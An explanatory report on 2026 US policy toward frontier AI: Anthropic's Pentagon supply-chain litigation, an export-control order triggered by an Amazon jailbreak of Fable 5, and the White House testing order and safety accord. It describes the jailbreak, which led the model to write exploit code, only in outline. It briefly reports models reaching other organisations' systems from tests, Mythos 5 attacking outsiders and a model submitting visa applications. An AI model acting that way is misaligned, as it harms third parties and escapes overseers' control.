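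Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. It pointed to an email from March 4, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael wrote of a new contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, officials and Anthropic were discussing how agencies might use Mythos.

#### The rulings

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 against Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under section 3252. Lin (2026) wrote that the order did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

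On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the separate exclusion under section 4713, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly. Together, the two orders kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies continue using it. Defence contractors could still use it outside their Pentagon work.

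The final judgments came four weeks apart and pointed in opposite directions.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| **Was Anthropic a supply chain risk?** | No. The law is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the department could not be sure that it would perform as needed |
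| **Free speech** | The government retaliated against public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Due process** | Anthropic should have had notice first, since the government had shown no urgency | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands |

The laws' different wording explains part of this split, because an American company in a contract dispute fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusals of tasks from government users and on the dispute over a military operation. Lin found that the refusals at one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic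 had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the department before the exclusion that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the law required them to. Michael completed his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

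Anthropic lost one constitutional argument in California, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. It relied on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, but Lin held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Truman had tried to take over private mills, whereas Trump was instructing his own agencies about their suppliers. The directive failed instead because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process.

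The parties disagreed over whether the department could declare Anthropic a security risk and keep its products out of other firms' defence work. Nobody disputed that the department could stop buying Claude itself. The government said that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not raised this concern and that existing rules on suspending contractors appeared to cover it.

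The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to other developers, because most of them also train their models to refuse some requests. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Both CCIA, a technology trade association, and Rozenshtein had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The ruling poses less risk to a developer that accepts "all lawful uses", so the power gives the department leverage over contract terms. Here the department used that leverage to remove a developer's limits on its model, whereas Biden's order had sought information about safety.

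Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, disagreeing about whether Anthropic met the law's definition. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

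## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court ruled on it.

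### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The administration was already uneasy about who could use Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing to be threatened.

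Then researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem. Nolan says it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

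The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the findings. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), a Wired report. On June 12, after a series of calls between officials and Anthropic, the Commerce Department sent its letter, which reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline within hours.

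On June 26 the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide on July 1.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including any of its own employees who were not US citizens or permanent residents. The company had to apply through the department's online portal, and the requirement would last until the department sent another letter. Violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties.

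Is-informed letters are common in export control, but they are usually much narrower than the one sent to Anthropic, which covered every foreign person in the world. The department has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### The two legal grounds

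The letter cited two provisions. The first is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the requirement is close to a ban.

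The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for fearing such use. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Under the letter, a Canadian software engineer needed the same licence as a Russian military-intelligence officer. The department could answer that a foreign intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, and that the regulation covers military-intelligence services wherever they are located. But the Harvard Law Review observes that the department never explained in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

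The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", so a letter is an acceptable form. But the power applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the section. That process involves several agencies, including the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and requires a public comment period.

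There is no public evidence that the government put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through this process in the three days between their release and the letter. The department's position would be stronger if an earlier round had identified a category of technology that included them.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. That may be correct for letters in general, but it does not settle whether agencies must first identify the technology when the Commerce Department relies on section 4817.

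The same section also bars the department from using this power on anything exempt under section 1702(b) of Title 50, which protects "informational materials" such as publications from economic sanctions. Section 4817 applies this exemption to the power that the letter cited, although the Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit on sanctions but not on the export regulations. A court would still have to decide whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

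It was also unclear whether the rules covered the models. Mayer Brown explains that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, which the Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. The strength of that defence would depend on whether "disseminated" describes a model like Fable 5, which millions of people could use but not download.

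### Whether using a model counts as an export

A foreign person might receive a copy of a model's weights, the text it produces, or the ability to use it over the internet. The legal argument differs for each.

The export rules fit model weights best. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Sending the weights to a data centre in France would be a straightforward case, if weights are a controlled item. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic access to the files would probably be a deemed export, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review agree on this. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected staff and left the public service running. Rozenshtein adds that it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the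 jailbreak.

A model's outputs could themselves count as technology. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers working attack code that Fable 5 writes for a user abroad, if the code is necessary to develop a hacking tool already under export control. The Harvard Law Review accepts that this theory avoids the argument over "release", because the user plainly receives the code. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. The theory would also justify only a narrow control, since most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking.

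Controlling remote access affected by far the most people and has the weakest support in existing rules. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when it is exchanged orally or in writing. Someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer but doesn't see the model's weights, design or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the user receives the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

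The department's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of what a model can do this way, the argument goes, giving it access in effect transfers the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that a person wrote. This is slow and difficult, and the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. On this view, it would be odd to treat the possibility of copying a model through its answers more strictly.

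Rozenshtein called the legal framework for the order "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review called its backing "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than those phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein shared the doubt about remote use and wrote on June 15, the day before the letter became public. He thought a complete ban on foreign access would need a preventive justification, with the department showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous outputs. The Harvard Law Review's analysis drew on the letter itself, which made no such argument about outputs.

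In January, the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled US technology over the internet. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. It is only suggestive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that already exists, and the Senate had not passed this one when the department acted. If the bill became law, the question of "release" would matter much less for a model already under export controls, but the department would still need a valid basis for controlling the model.

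### Limits on judicial review and the Legion case

These arguments are hard to raise in court. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions and requires public comment on many new rules. U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most functions under the Export Control Reform Act from those provisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot rely on the usual claim that officials had too little evidence. The comment period in section 4817 still applies, but the exemption leaves fewer ways to enforce it.

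Legion LegalTech, a US litigation software company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company had employees in Canada, and Fable 5 was "integral" to its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind many US sanctions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

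Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. No judge decided whether a prompt and a reply count as an export. The department could use the same reasoning again, and any short order may end before a court can review it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials described the jailbreak as a grave flaw. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI czar, wrote that it could make a "cyber weapon" usable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking ability through Fable 5. The NSA's reported conclusion supports this account. Unnamed sources told Semafor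 that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a narrow problem. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and Anthropic had seen it reveal a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It also said that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

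Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same results. By its account, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of the flaws.

This comparison is the strongest public evidence on the point, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It shows that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but not how far someone could have pushed the technique. Anthropic assessed the actual results in Amazon's report, while the NSA reportedly considered what an attacker might achieve by removing the guardrails altogether. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government, and the NSA's conclusion became public through unnamed sources.

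Anthropic has some support inside the Commerce Department. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government needs to explain why its testers reached this view while the NSA believed that an attacker could strip the protections away. The safeguards may have been better than any other model's but still too weak for a model this skilled at hacking.

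More than 80 security specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, also sided with Anthropic. In an open letter, they called the threat overstated and asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers objected that the ban hampered legitimate defensive work. These specialists' experience gives their objections some weight, but it is unclear how much of the government's evidence they had seen.

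#### The calls before the order

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. Most of these claims come from unnamed people.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Release of Fable 5** | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, an official told Axios | The government explicitly approved the release |
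| **Warning** | Officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate, according to Politico | Officials gave no earlier warning and asked the company to remove the model within 90 minutes |
| **Reaching Amodei** | The company claimed that he was at a wellness retreat, an official told Fox Business | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| **Response** | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Sacks | The company never refused to fix anything |

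Parts of both accounts could be true. Fortune's (2026) reconstruction of the day in June found that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to build and test its fix, so withdrawal was the only realistic way to comply. Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Officials could fairly call that a refusal, and Anthropic could fairly say that it had never refused to work on a fix.

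The government's reasons also varied. In the first report of the order, Axios' *Scoop*, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Fixing the jailbreak would not have met that concern. But Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible.

Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Hegseth added to that suspicion when he presented the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection, and a White House official told Axios that the disputes were completely unrelated. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, according to Rozenshtein. But an official told Axios that no other model on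 the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That would explain the difference in treatment if the administration was concerned about the underlying model, but it is less convincing if the concern was the particular results in Amazon's report.

### The terms for lifting the order

The Commerce Department first eased the order on June 26, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on a government-approved list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose work on the models the first order had restricted. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a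 two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time, so for a few days the department chose which customers could use a private company's product.

By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

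The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably safe, so that a small failure would be unlikely to expose anything dangerous. It acknowledges that the new classifier flags even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The benefit may have been small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws.

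Lutnick's letter of June 30 withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, criticises the letter for setting no criteria for reimposing it and offering no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm also notes that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

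Anthropic's public version is more detailed. The company promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Breaking these promises carries no penalty in itself, but the department could respond with a new, binding licence requirement, so Anthropic is not entirely free to abandon them.

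#### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was harder to resolve because companies and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal, which Spencer Fane compares to the standard scoring system for software flaws, would rate a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
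|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| **Breadth** | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

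Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria based on Anthropic's evidence, but it could score high on both if the NSA's reported view is correct. With a shared scale, both sides would have known to compare the results with those of weaker models and to try the technique on other tasks, though the scale would not have settled their disagreement. The proposal gave no score at which a government should step in, and it left much of the measuring to companies with a stake in the result. Anthropic did promise to monitor reports around the clock and to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks.

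### Effects of the order and questions from Congress

The order got the government a tighter filter and promises of earlier access to Anthropic's future models in less than three weeks. Whether the order prevented any attacks is unknown. If Anthropic's comparison was right, attackers could have used other models throughout, including ones the order did not cover.

The security teams approved to use Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks because of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Allied governments and companies abroad lost access too, and several politicians took this as a warning about depending on American technology. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and observed that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order had undercut the government's programme to promote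 exports of American AI (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models.

The settlement also left other risks unaddressed, as it dealt mainly with people who get past a model's safeguards. Less than a month later, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers had turned off those safeguards.

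On June 18, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions about the department's actions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, and whether it would follow the public process in section 4817 if it applied such controls more widely.

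At Kessler's hearing in July, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the June 2 executive order, which relies on voluntary cooperation. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate.

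## The White House's voluntary testing framework and company accord

On June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the order that Representative Bera asked about. The order's testing scheme is voluntary, and so is the accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29. These two documents set out the administration's general approach to frontier models, whereas the export letter applied to one developer.

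### The order of June 2

In May, the White House abruptly postponed an almost identical draft of the order after it had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The White House's final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up tests for "covered frontier models". A model is covered based on its hacking ability, not its skill in biology or chemistry or its tendency to act outside its instructions.

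Three departments run the scheme: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The order gave them 60 days, until August 1, to develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

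Biden's 2023 order based its threshold on the number of computing operations used to train a model, which any developer could calculate. A threshold based on ability matches the danger more closely, because it can cover a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a large one that is not. But a developer cannot apply a classified threshold itself, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

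The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. That matters because CAISI reportedly had more confidence in Fable 5's safeguards than the NSA did.

A developer that takes part can do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
3. work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will have early access.

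The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before the public release. Government testers would have had access to Mythos Preview before the Glasswing partners did. The order sets no minimum testing period and no interval between the partners' access and general release. It also doesn't say what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

The tests measure what a model can do, but the dispute over Fable 5 was about how well its safeguards held. Testers could have classed the model as covered and still known little about its filters. On June 30, Anthropic went further than the order and promised testers early access to safeguards as well as models.

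#### The clause on licensing

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This protects developers less than it may seem to, because it stops agencies from treating the testing scheme as a new source of power but leaves their existing powers in place. Section 5 adds that the order does not impair any authority the law gives a department.

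Ten days later, the Commerce Department required an export licence for two Anthropic models. This did not contradict the order, because the department relied on export-control law, which the order had not changed.

#### The clearinghouse and other defensive measures

Section 2(d) deals with the backlog of software repairs. It told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three tasks:

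- to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that different groups do not get in one another's way
- to find flaws and confirm that they are real
- to decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches.

Deciding which flaws to fix first may be the most useful of these tasks, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. But the order gives the clearinghouse no money of its own for repairs. A separate provision directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, although finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck.

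The order's binding instructions apply to the government itself. CISA must issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems, and it must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution could affect the attackers of autumn 2026 more directly than any test of a new model, if investigators can identify them and bring them to court.

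### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the testing framework in August, but the administration decided not to publish it. CBS News reported in September that it was still unpublished. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups welcomed his efforts to advance AI safely but said the framework "must be public". They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

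Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the tests were published, attackers would learn which skills the government considers most dangerous, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below the threshold. Companies also need to know that testers will not leak their trade secrets.

The order requires only the tests, not the framework itself, to be classified. The administration could have published the rules on how long testers keep a model, who may see it and how a developer can dispute a finding, while withholding the test questions and results.

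Because the framework is secret, outsiders have little way of knowing which models have gone through it, whether testers used the full 30 days, or whether any developer declined to take part. Most public information about government testing in 2026 comes from companies and from disputes. For example, Anthropic disclosed CAISI's tests of the Fable 5 safeguards, but those took place in June.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that fears about hacking had forced officials into "improvised regulation" twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both happened before the framework was finished, so neither shows how it works in practice.

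### The accord of September 29

The order focused on the risk that attackers would obtain a model like Mythos. By September, developers were also having trouble containing their own models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

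On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to machines more capable than people. The document, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", consists of one page of text and a page of signatures.

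Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends. They apply during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
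2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers a gap in the June order, because controls on training and testing could have caught the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

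The accord's fourth layer could help when executives ignore their own staff, because safety warnings should also reach directors who do not run the company day to day, although those directors might still decide to do nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company months before its agents broke into other organisations' computers.

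#### What the wording commits companies to

Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish the four layers, while Free Press Journal describes them as requirements. "Should" is more accurate because the document is not legally binding. The signatories did say they were committed to the measures whether or not these became law.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu calls the reference vague. The accord does not call for legislation, and Trump continued to oppose a federal law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On the same day, a Republican senator blocked Warner's AI risk-management bill.

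The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Mascellino, Basu and Duball give Musk's company as xAI, while The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) gives it as SpaceX, as the White House did in December. SpaceX acquired xAI earlier in 2026, so both names refer to the same AI business. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

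The accord set no dates and no consequences for a company that ignores it. None of the four layers gives the government a role, so they include neither government access to models before release nor a duty to report incidents to the government. The auditors' findings go to the board, with no promise to publish them. The layers also do nothing to slow development, although several companies at the meeting had called for a slower pace.

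| | Order of June 2 | Accord of September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Hacking ability | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in unintended ways |
| **Stage** | Before release to trusted partners | Training and deployment |
| **Who does the checking** | Government testers | The company, an auditor it hires and its board |
| **Who receives the results** | The government, which may share them with developers | The company's board |
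| **Penalty for not taking part** | None | None |

If a company followed both the framework and the accord, the government would test its models' hacking ability and private auditors would review its internal controls. But the government might not see the audits, and the auditors might not see the classified test results.

### The task force and the December deadlines

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force soon took its first "action" in response to another testing incident, in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications.

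Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group formally adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the group also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The instruction addressed incident reporting, which the accord did not cover, but like an executive order it has no legal force of its own.

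The first dates for the accord came on December 3, after the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| **December 31, 2026** | Hire an external auditor |
| **December 31, 2026** | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
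| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| **January 31, 2027** | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company's board committee will therefore judge whether the company has complied. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet in time. It does not provide for the task force to review compliance itself.

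The timetable also limits what directors can learn from the first reviews. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could meet in January before its auditor has reported. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting. Directors can confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but they may not yet have evidence that the controls work.

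It is also uncertain how independent the directors will be. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, so the members of the committee overseeing the company's safety controls will depend on him for their seats.

### The companies' reasons for signing

Zuckerberg and Amodei described the accord as "a start". Zuckerberg told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would do. Amodei, who has pressed harder than other executives for slower development, said AI carried "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. He said the companies needed to work together to win the AI race "and win safely". Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation, and said safety was how companies earned trust.

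The accord's provisions on outside evaluation also match what some developers already wanted. According to Axios, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in July that everyone at the frontier of AI agreed that third parties should test systems and use the results to develop standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

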